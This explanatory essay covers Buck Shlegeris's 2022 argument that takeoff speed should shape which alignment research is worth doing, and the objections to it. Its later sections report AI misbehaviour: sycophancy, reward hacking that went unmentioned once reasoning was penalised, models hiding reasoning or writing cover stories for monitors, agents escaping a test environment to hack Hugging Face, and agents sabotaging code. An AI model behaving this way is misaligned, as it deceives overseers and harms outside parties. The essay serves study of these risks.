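# Buck Shlegeris on how takeoff speed should shape work on AI risk

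## Takeoff speed and the 2022 post

On 13 April 2022 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, published a two-page post on the forum LessWrong titled *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. He claimed that the right research to do now depends on how important AI becomes before it reaches human level. If weaker AI has greatly changed the world by then, companies and ordinary researchers will have run into many of the safety problems and will be working on them. If it has not, the people who worry about catastrophe should expect to do most of the work.

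Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, though researchers disagree about exactly what qualifies. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Takeover risk is the risk that a capable enough system with the wrong aims will seize control from people. It is a large part of what Shlegeris's readers mean by existential risk (often shortened to "x-risk"), which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

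Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also comes up throughout the dispute over the post. In this training technique, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Several large AI organisations adopted RLHF in the months before April 2022. It makes their products more useful, so nobody had to persuade them with warnings of extinction. Some of Shlegeris's readers still considered it part of the danger, because it can reward a model for faults that raters miss.

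AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI's transition from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Writers disagree about when takeoff begins and what to measure, so the post is easy to misread without knowing which definition Shlegeris had in mind.

### Three definitions of takeoff speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. On his scale, which AI Impacts sets out, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He measures only from the point when AGI exists, so AI's earlier effects on the world don't count.

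In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) focused on those earlier years and proposed an economic measure of them. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

Even a "slow" takeoff involves rapid growth. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The word "complete" also matters, because the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If output grows by 3% a year for three years and then by 100% in the fourth, it more than doubles over the four years, but only because of the fourth, so the takeoff counts as fast. If output grows by 19% a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth,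 the takeoff counts as slow.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and he thought this AI would already transform the world. He put the likely gap between AI that could produce 50% annual growth and AI that could produce 100% at years, rather than months or decades. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

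Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, went through Christiano's essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that every powerful system has a precursor but denied that the precursor must have much effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, the pile was almost critical and powered nothing. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano's essay had argued that the chimpanzee case was different because evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so usefulness should rise more steadily with AI. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might develop differently, not that we should expect it to.

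Yudkowsky also expected regulation and institutional reluctance to keep AI from showing up in growth figures until very late, so world output could grow at its usual rate until a catastrophe. This is a fair worry about Christiano's measure even for someone who shares his expectations, because AI could matter enormously to the people who build and use it while the whole economy grows at 3%.

Shlegeris uses a looser definition than either man. His post calls a takeoff slow if AGI emerges in a world where powerful AI short of AGI is "already a really big deal", and fast if earlier AI has not changed the world much by then. Like Christiano, he focuses on the period before the most powerful systems exist, but he uses no growth figures and sets no threshold for a "big deal", so borderline cases are open to argument. The looser definition still suits his purpose, because a company can discover that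 its AI product misbehaves long before world output measurably changes.

Bostrom's definition and the one in the post can give opposite answers about the same events. Imagine that AI transforms one industry after another for ten years, that AGI then arrives, and that superintelligence follows within a week. By Bostrom's clock this is a fast takeoff. In the post's sense it is a slow one, because AI was already a very big deal when AGI came. (Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the post, wanted to time something else again: how fast AI systems become agents with aims of their own.)

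### Takeoff speed and timelines

Takeoff speed is also different from timelines, the field's word for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Two worlds could both reach AGI in 2035. In one, AI has taken over office work, run laboratories and caused a small but steady number of accidents over the previous decade, and every large company employs people to keep its systems under control. In the other, AI remains a minor tool until a single project makes a breakthrough in spring 2035. The timelines are the same, but someone deciding in 2025 what to research would have quite different work to do in each world.

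Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026) that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a longer wait for the starting point. To separate takeoff speed from timing, she fixes the date at 2028. She supposes that AI can then do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, those fields would make in each calendar year.

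On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The new systems then need only months, weeks or days to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the view that Cotra says would count as slow, the feedback loop cannot start until machines have also taken over the physical side of making AI. Progress is more gradual, and signs of it appear in the physical world before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking. Even so, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. That would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, and "slow" here does not mean that people would have decades to adjust.

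Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk hold neither view and expect no takeoff at all, because they think automated science will make research only modestly faster or just keep it from stagnating. She traces a wide range of disputes to disagreement about takeoff speed. A six-month lead in AI would let a country dominate its rivals if those six months brought centuries of progress in weapons technology, but would give it much less of an advantage otherwise. Whether misaligned AI could wipe people out also depends on takeoff speed, as does the value of slowing AI down to gain a year or two.

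Cotra measures progress in physical technology, mostly after AI can do a scientist's job, so her post is not direct evidence for Shlegeris's claims about the period before that. But she reached a similar diagnosis. Shlegeris had found that people inside AI safety misunderstood one another because they pictured different takeoffs, and Cotra finds the same split between people who are worried about AI and people who are not. She adds that people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by "AGI", which makes their takeoffs look longer than they are.

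### The definition in December 2026

That complication matters for anyone applying the post's definition today, because people don't agree that AGI has arrived. There is now plenty of evidence about how much AI systems matter even when they aren't generally accepted as AGI, and some of the clearest comes from the companies that build them.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic began to publish figures on how much of its own research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a human supervises. AI worked alongside people on more than 90% of the research, and Claude did not operate fully on its own in any part of it, according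 to the Reuters report published by KSL as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The 26% figure is uncertain because it rests partly on Claude's own ratings, though that would not easily account for so large a rise in six months.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI instead measured how often its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, finish the research jobs that staff give them. The estimated success rate for jobs that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For jobs of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Part of the gain may come from researchers learning which jobs to delegate. The agents' success also varies widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed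 at about three quarters of the harder programming work on the software that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

On the post's definition, half of the question looks settled. Whether AGI is already here or still years off, it will not have arrived in a world like that of April 2022, when AI was still marginal. The best evidence on how fast things will move next is mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. However, METR had no controlled experiment, and messier research may not have sped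 up as much.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR's staff were concerned that the acceleration could compound and saw no shortage of computing power or data that would stop it. The staff also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. World output has not doubled in any four-year period, so Christiano's test has no result yet. A takeoff that is slow in the post's sense could still be fast on Bostrom's timescale.

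### How Shlegeris came to write the post

Shlegeris worked at MIRI before joining Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory in Berkeley, in mid-2021. He was its chief technology officer when he wrote the post, and Redwood Research now lists him as chief executive. He had left Yudkowsky's organisation for one whose board included Christiano, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate over takeoff speed.

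His views had started to move before that. In September 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, under the title *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He recalled there that he used to argue for the danger of AI on the assumption that superintelligence would appear in a world much like the present one. He was still making that argument about five years earlier, he wrote, "right before I started changing my mind on takeoff speeds". That puts the start of the change at around 2020. (His quarrel with the book is over whether a changed world would alter the outcome.)

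By 2022 Shlegeris was mostly persuaded that takeoff would be slow. He wrote the post because he had noticed that he still assumed a fast takeoff whenever he pictured how AGI would come about. This had spoiled his conversations with people who expected a slow takeoff. He had even misunderstood what kind of work some of them thought they were doing when they proposed alignment methods. He wrote that he had realized how large the effect was only a few days before.

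The post drew about 139 points and 27 comments, many of them objections. LessWrong holds a yearly vote on which older posts have held up, and *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, from February 2024, ranks this one 58th (numbered 57, because the list starts at 0) of the 161 posts that ended with a positive score, out of 5,330 published in 2022. Of its two short reviews, one seems to be by Shlegeris himself, since its writer calls the point "really crucial" and says he was correct to make it. The other calls the point underrated and complains that safety researchers often do much worse work because they don't think about it enough.

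## The argument: work on what others will leave undone

If takeoff is slow, Shlegeris's argument in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* comes down to four steps:

1. Many alignment problems will appear first in AI systems that are too weak to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those problems will bother the companies that build and sell the systems, so the companies will work on them.
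3. A research project is worth little if somebody else would have done it anyway.
4. People worried about existential risk should therefore look for the parts of the alignment problem that others will leave undone, and work on those.

In a fast takeoff the argument never gets started. Takeover risk never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so no wave of commercial research arrives, and the people who already worry have little reason to ask what everyone else will do. (Shlegeris expects them to "cause" most alignment research in that case, which would cover paying for it or talking others into it.)

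The third step isn't specific to AI. This way of thinking is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money, and Shlegeris addressed his advice to its members. The claim about companies is more contentious but fairly modest. It requires only that people in industry dislike products that misbehave, even if they don't fear extinction. The essay *Success without dignity* makes a similar point about the feedback that companies use in training. AI companies have ordinary reasons to make this feedback accurate, which could lead them to invest heavily in breaking tasks into parts, studying the inner workings of models, and having AI systems debate or supervise one another.

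### A collaboration across time

Shlegeris wrote that in a fast takeoff, people who work on alignment are much like a normal research field. They want a technical problem solved, so they try to solve it. In a slow takeoff, they are in "a weird collaboration across time" with a much larger group, the AI researchers who will one day be in charge of aligning their own powerful systems. He expected most of these researchers not to be longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future). He feared they would not be cautious enough in some ways and would fail to plan ahead in others.

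The two groups can't coordinate their work, because many of the later researchers haven't entered the field yet. The early group has to guess what the later one will do and do the rest. This is why Shlegeris says choosing a project in a slow takeoff depends on sociological predictions about what will be obvious to whom, and when.

Suppose a chatbot invents court cases. Lawyers notice, customers complain, and the company's engineers start working on the problem that week. Now suppose a model writes subtly flawed safety research and its reviewers approve it. Nobody complains because nobody knows about the flaws. The second fault is far more likely to be neglected, even though the two might look equally interesting as technical problems. Companies might also notice a problem too late to solve it, for example if they notice it six months before they build a dangerous system and the solution takes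 three years of research.

### Two projects in two worlds

When a reader asked for an example, Shlegeris compared two lines of research. He was not excited about making human feedback more sample-efficient, which means getting the same improvement in a model from fewer human ratings. He thought that people with no interest in takeover risk would eventually want this and would probably succeed quickly. He was fairly excited about applying human oversight to tasks that people find hard to check. He considered that important for preventing takeover, and he expected machine-learning researchers as a whole to put it off. (He wasn't sure that feedback efficiency was a good example, because general progress in AI might largely solve the problem without anyone working on it directly.)

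Some invented numbers show how takeoff speed could change the choice. Let the value of a project be the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the chance that nobody else does it, and assume solving either problem would bring the same benefit. Suppose work on feedback efficiency has a 0.5 chance of succeeding and work on hard oversight has a 0.3 chance. In the fast world, there is a 0.05 chance that others do each project. In the slow world, the chance that others do the work is 0.9 for feedback efficiency and 0.3 for hard oversight.

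| Project | Chance of success | Value in the fast world | Value in the slow world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback efficiency | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Hard oversight | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 |

The ranking reverses even though neither project has become easier or harder. In the fast world, feedback efficiency is worth about two-thirds more than hard oversight, but in the slow world hard oversight is worth about four times as much.

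The ranking changes in a slow takeoff only because other people's effort is uneven. If others had a 0.9 chance of doing each project, feedback efficiency would again be the better choice, with a value of 0.05 against 0.03 for hard oversight. A researcher can use this unevenness only if she can tell where the gaps will be, though her estimate doesn't need to be very precise. With the other numbers fixed, hard oversight is the better choice in the slow world as long as others have more than a 58% chance of doing feedback efficiency.

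The formula also counts work as wasted if anyone else ever does it, although having a solution two years earlier could matter a great deal. It assumes that solving either problem would be equally beneficial, whereas Shlegeris liked hard oversight partly because he thought it mattered for preventing takeover. If solving it were worth twice as much, hard oversight would score higher in the fast world too, by 0.57 to 0.475, and takeoff speed would not affect the choice.

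### "IDA is futurism, not a proposal"

Shlegeris's change of mind also altered how he saw several well-known alignment methods. In the post, he quotes a note he had recently written about something he had been "historically wrong about", in which he names three of these methods.

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model fail, then training the model on them. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes its use on classifiers that screen story continuations. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a scheme of Paul Christiano's, described in Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. It trains a model to imitate what a person can do with help from several copies of that model, then repeats the process with the improved model. In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner.

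Shlegeris had worked on the second of these methods. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a person who splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the model answer those, and combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The person with several copies always does a little better than the model alone, so the model has something to learn from. They tested this on five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a program in place of the person. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, and needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question rather than tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments couldn't show whether people can split up messy real-world questions this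 way.

Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska, the other suggests Bali, and the first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge only has to understand this point, not think of it. In the paper's one experiment, the judge was a simple classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two systems competed to convince it.

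By 2022 Shlegeris thought that developers would obviously use simple versions of all three methods. People who are used to asking an AI system questions will ask it to help them evaluate the next system, and setting two systems against each other is an easy idea. He now saw Christiano and Geoffrey Irving as having tried to work out the natural limits of what people would do anyway, and no longer as having thought of something that nobody outside alignment would ever have tried. He summed this up as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", a slogan he called slightly exaggerated.

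Research on the methods can still be worthwhile. Shlegeris said it wasn't obvious whether people would take them to their limits, so one place to look for neglected work is the gap between the simple version and the best one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests how large that gap could be. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such improvement. When weaker AI models were the judges, none of the tested ways of combining several judges significantly improved the group's accuracy. A company in a hurry would presumably use AI judges, since they cost less than people. It could therefore adopt debate on its own initiative and get little from it.

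### When AI can do the research

Shlegeris linked to a comment by Christiano as an example of the approach he had in mind, apparently one on Jan Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up alignment research, and then using it to help align more capable systems.

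Leike argued that such a system wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. He also finds it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one, so people might let a model produce a million ideas and keep the best. He acknowledged as an important drawback that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment.

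Leike's proposal widens the question of what others will do, because the others now include AI systems. Christiano took this seriously about his own career. He wrote that weak AI systems that improve alignment were a significant part of his optimism, and also a major reason why his work might turn out not to matter in the long run. But he gave four reasons to do alignment research before AI can do it:

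- AI might be better at causing trouble than at alignment, and so become dangerous before it solves the problem. Christiano thought it more realistic that AI would lag at some parts of alignment, which people would still have to do.
- It may be hard to tell whether an AI system's alignment research is any good. People who have done a lot of this research themselves are more likely to know what to look for.
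- Some work has to happen in order, and then a burst of extra labour at the end can't make up for a late start.
- Alignment may be impossible. The earlier people find that out, the better their chance of avoiding dangerous kinds of AI altogether.

He concluded that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly.

Other readers doubted that people could judge the results. One objected that developers who select proposals that look promising to a reviewer will also select ones that fool the reviewer. Leike replied that people probably couldn't tell every good proposal from every bad one on their own. He was more hopeful about reviewers who had AI systems to help find flaws.

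Leike's idea is now an active area of research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes setting Claude to work on a miniature version of a future problem, in which a weak model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. In seven days, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the stronger model's full ability. Nine copies of Claude closed 97% of it in five more days, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, though the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the results in production.

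A few months later, Anthropic published *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, about a test in which Claude trained other models to correct ten common faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic reported that the best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These results are impressive, but public benchmarks already measure faults of this kind, so Claude could tell when it was making progress. Christiano's second reason was about research that has no such benchmarks. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem remained open but increasingly looked solvable.

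### How Shlegeris chose his own research

In a talk at an effective altruism conference in early 2023, Shlegeris explained how he used this kind of reasoning himself. He imagined a company that could soon deploy AI powerful enough to transform the world, and that feared a catastrophe from someone else's AI if it held back. He saw his job as making a period of one or two years go well. At the start, AI would not be very important, and by the end the economy would be doubling every month or so. He considered earlier problems other people's responsibility and did not think he could control what happened afterward.

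This fits poorly with the post. If AI isn't very important until a year or two before everything changes, companies have little time to run into alignment problems and work on them. Shlegeris may have meant that AI would be unimportant only compared with what came next, and he told the audience that the length of the period was just a guess about takeoff speed. But the shorter the period, the less work anyone can count on others to do.

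He assumed that the company would handle alignment sensibly, and asked how technical research done now could improve on its plan. He tried to ask of each technique whether it was better than what would be in the plan by default. He then sorted research into five classes, according to the reason for expecting it to help:

- "Ready to go" research produces a technique that already works and that a company would use if it had to align AGI today. OpenAI's work on training models to point out flaws in the output of other models was his example.
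- Worst-case techniques would work whatever future AI systems turned out to be like, so they don't depend on predictions.
- "Gain of function" research, a term from virology, creates demonstrations of AI systems misbehaving in ways that resemble the feared catastrophe.
- Low-hanging fruit is research that is cheap, easy and seems somewhat relevant.
- "Big if true" research is difficult and has no use yet but would be extremely valuable if it succeeded. He put most attempts to read and edit the inner workings of models here.

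He expected the best mix to change as AGI approached. Once researchers had demonstrations of real failures, simple tricks would become more attractive because people could test which ones worked. There would also be less time for worst-case techniques and long shots. A good demonstration is therefore especially useful in a slow takeoff. Even if its makers never fixed the problem, a much larger number of later researchers would have something realistic to practise on.

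Shlegeris guessed that all this thinking had made his previous year's research perhaps twice as good, not vastly better. He thought he might have done about as well by deciding that it would be nice to know what happens inside neural networks and then doing good science. Doubling the value of a year's work would still be a big gain, but this was one person's estimate of his own output. He added that he might conclude in a year that he had been wasting his time.

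### What follows for careers

The post is about choosing research and hardly mentions careers, so any career advice is an inference from it. One fairly safe inference is that knowing what AI companies are doing is useful. In a slow takeoff, someone who works at a company, or regularly talks to people who do, can see which problems already have people working on them. That should help her choose better projects than an equally talented outsider would. In a fast takeoff this knowledge is less useful, because few people besides those worried about AI risk are working on the problem anyway.

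Richard Korzekwa commented on the post that the argument went further than Shlegeris had taken it. He thought early problems in a slow takeoff would also reveal a lot about what is going wrong, and that people could prepare now to notice it and respond. He wasn't sure what this would involve, but suggested building relationships with whoever will develop the systems, or working on ways to diagnose and fix problems that are likely to carry over to later AI. For someone choosing what to learn, this favours becoming good at investigating misbehaving models in general, rather than training for ten years to work on one specific problem that industry may have solved by the time she is ready.

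## Objections: will problems be visible, and will industry's fixes help?

In a comment on the post, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, accepted Shlegeris's picture of a slow takeoff but rejected his conclusions from it. Wentworth agreed that many alignment problems would appear early, in weak systems, but he expected companies to train those systems in ways that hide the problems, because customers can't tell a hidden problem from no problem. The systems that seemed most successful at any given time would be the ones whose training had favoured hidden faults over visible ones. He thought RLHF had already started this, and he concluded that takeover risk would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, even in a slow takeoff.

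This threatens the step in Shlegeris's argument where problems bother companies enough to make them act. One commenter objected that RLHF teaches a model to avoid actions that people would label as bad, which is not quite the same as avoiding bad actions. The difference matters only when raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, because training then pushes the model towards whatever answers they approve, good or bad.

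### The Facebook news feed

Shlegeris replied that if the public used such systems widely, people would find it pretty obvious that the systems were somewhat misaligned. He said that most machine-learning researchers have used Facebook's news feed, and largely for that reason agree that it optimizes for clicks in a way people dislike. He also expected small AI catastrophes to make takeover risk more obvious, and said impressive systems could do the same. Many people had become more worried over the previous five years because they had watched AI do clever things, even though they would never have claimed beforehand that it couldn't.

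Wentworth thought Shlegeris had stopped the story too early. Unhappy customers push Facebook to switch to a different measure, as he recalled it had done. The next fault is harder to see, because someone in an echo chamber likes what the feed shows her. Other people can still see that it is bad for everyone else, so Facebook comes under pressure again. After enough rounds, the faults left are ones that nobody notices or that nobody traces to the feed. Fixing visible faults can also create subtle ones. He said, for example, that Facebook had tried to fight misinformation by promoting an official account of events that was itself often wrong.

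Shlegeris had no widely recognised example of a fully hidden fault, and said there probably wouldn't be one soon, since most people don't notice such faults. This part of his case is therefore hard to test. But his case also requires that companies can remove the faults customers see and that people's worry about takeover stays roughly where it was, and both of these can be checked. Another reader found the comparison with social media too gloomy, because "don't do something nearly all humans really dislike" is easier to define than a healthy public debate.

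### What training hides

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

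Both men could cite this episode as evidence. The fault was noticed within days and the company fixed it, much as Shlegeris predicted. But the trial users had preferred the worse model, and Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* defines sycophancy much as Wentworth does, as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without being better. OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably an improvement on thumbs-up ratings, but it would not catch milder flattery that people keep enjoying for years.

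Google came across a cleaner example by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly reached the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

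If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

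This strongly supports Wentworth's mechanism, especially since nobody at Google was trying to hide anything. It supports his forecast less strongly, because the run was small, no product came out of it, and Google found the hidden hacks by comparing what the model wrote with what it did. A developer can therefore detect some faults that a customer never would. Google also gave the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning, so at least one company has resisted this practice after seeing its effects.

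Developers may not keep this advantage. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that the misaligned behaviour seen so far was the easy kind. Models wrote out their bad reasons in full, misbehaved openly, and fell for scenarios that researchers had invented to provoke them. He expected more capable models to hide such behaviour better. A year later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Her sources are anonymous, but their accounts are close to what Hubinger expected.

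### Is takeover risk more obvious now?

Wentworth's forecast about people has held up worse than his account of training. An incident in July 2026 came very close to Shlegeris's "small catastrophe". During a security test, OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Scientific American* covered the hack in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), so the news reached well beyond the AI industry. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents had used a message board to coordinate the attack, trying to improve their performance on the test.

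By September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, such as models bypassing guardrails, escaping test environments or trying to get around monitors. The number is less alarming than it sounds, because the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the laboratory. In one experiment where escaping was the only way to complete the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Even so, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Mills says the Hugging Face attack and later incidents led top executives to call for a slowdown.

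The incidents also weaken Wentworth's claim that visible problems don't last. Researchers have been publishing examples of reasoning models gaming their tests since late 2024, and the companies have strong reasons to stop it, but it was still embarrassing them two years later. A visible problem disappears only if somebody knows how to remove it or at least hide it. The persistence of this one makes Shlegeris's forecast more plausible.

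More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. These sources are not a representative sample of staff, and some insiders thought the problem was fixable. Still, takeover risk very likely looks more obvious to these people than it did in 2022.

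On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. He told reporters that the dangers were becoming more visible as AI grew more capable and more widely used, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta, however, would rather develop AI at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

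People could have become more worried because they saw AI misbehave or because they saw how capable it was. Among company staff, these reasons are hard to separate. The advances in mathematics, science and cybersecurity that shocked researchers also made the models harder to contain, and Mills lists reward hacking and hidden reasoning among the reasons for alarm. The executives' call for a slowdown seems to have been prompted more by misbehaviour. By contrast, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the first two dangers Guterres named to the Security Council on 24 November were AI in warfare and the spread of falsehoods. An AI system can contribute to both while doing exactly what its user wants.

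Shlegeris had said that either small catastrophes or impressive systems could make people worry, so his prediction does well whichever worried them more. But the difference matters for his advice about research. A company frightened by what its model can do might delay a release or ask for regulation without learning which fault to fix, while a company whose agents have just broken into another business has a specific problem to work on.

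### A thousand and one patches

Even if companies see the problems and work on them, the work might not help with AGI. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined a programmer building a self-driving car in a simulator. The car exploits a flaw in how he scores its driving, so he adjusts the scoring and tries again. He ends up with 1,001 patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, and a car that behaves reasonably most of the time. The patches apply only to cars, and Hobson thought the strategy of patching until things work would not carry over to AGI either. If the economy filled up with systems like this, takeoff would be slow, but all the industrial work on alignment would be useless.

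Companies do patch problems. OpenAI first responded to the flattering update by changing the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night. Its plans after the Hugging Face attack are more mixed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists tighter network security, which mostly protects the company's own research systems. It also lists plans to monitor models' reasoning, do more alignment work at two stages of training, and audit the results. These last three measures could apply to many later models.

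Hobson also assumes a separate system for each job, with its own hand-adjusted goals. The leading companies instead use a few general models for almost everything, so a fix is more likely to carry over from one job to another. One example is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable in that setting, so that it is less likely to become dishonest elsewhere. Hubinger counts it among the ways researchers have begun to mitigate the broader misalignment that reward hacking causes. Reward hacking was a nuisance in commercial training, but it led to work on this broader misalignment, which is much closer to what Shlegeris's readers feared.

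Hobson didn't mention that a list of 1,001 patches might be useless against the next version of the same system, let alone AGI. Executives told Mills that restricting agents often fails, because developers have to anticipate every way the agents could go wrong, and agents find techniques that may never have occurred to a human.

### Agents that prefer romance

Ryan Greenblatt, now at Redwood Research, thought the value of industry's work would depend on when AI systems became agents with aims of their own. AI could take over a large part of the economy long before that happened. He described two ways a slow takeoff might go.

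In Shlegeris's deliberately silly scenario with early agents, a future GPT model prefers writing romance to anything else. It understands what training is, and it would take over the world if it could, which is somewhat obvious to the company. It tries to work out when it is no longer in training and then steers its answers towards romance. Retraining only produces other quirks, such as repeatedly asking people to send it cryptocurrency. The company has reason to care even if it doesn't believe in existential risk, because the problem is embarrassing, seems to be getting worse, and forces it to throw away 20% of the model's output for being too romantic.

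If agents arrive late, AI still spreads through the economy, but nothing close to human-level agency appears until just before the end. The alignment problems before then include reward hacking and failure to follow instructions. Greenblatt thought industry's work on these might do little to reduce existential risk, so people worried about that risk should choose much the same research as in a fast takeoff. If agents arrive early, he expected problems to be more obvious and companies to do more useful work.

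The world of 2026 is closer to the one with early agents. Companies use agents widely, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives case studies of leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working autonomously. Misbehaviour is also expensive, as OpenAI's pause in training shows. But much of it is still reward hacking, which Greenblatt listed under late agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to do better on a test that OpenAI had given them, which is quite different from having a secret goal of their own.

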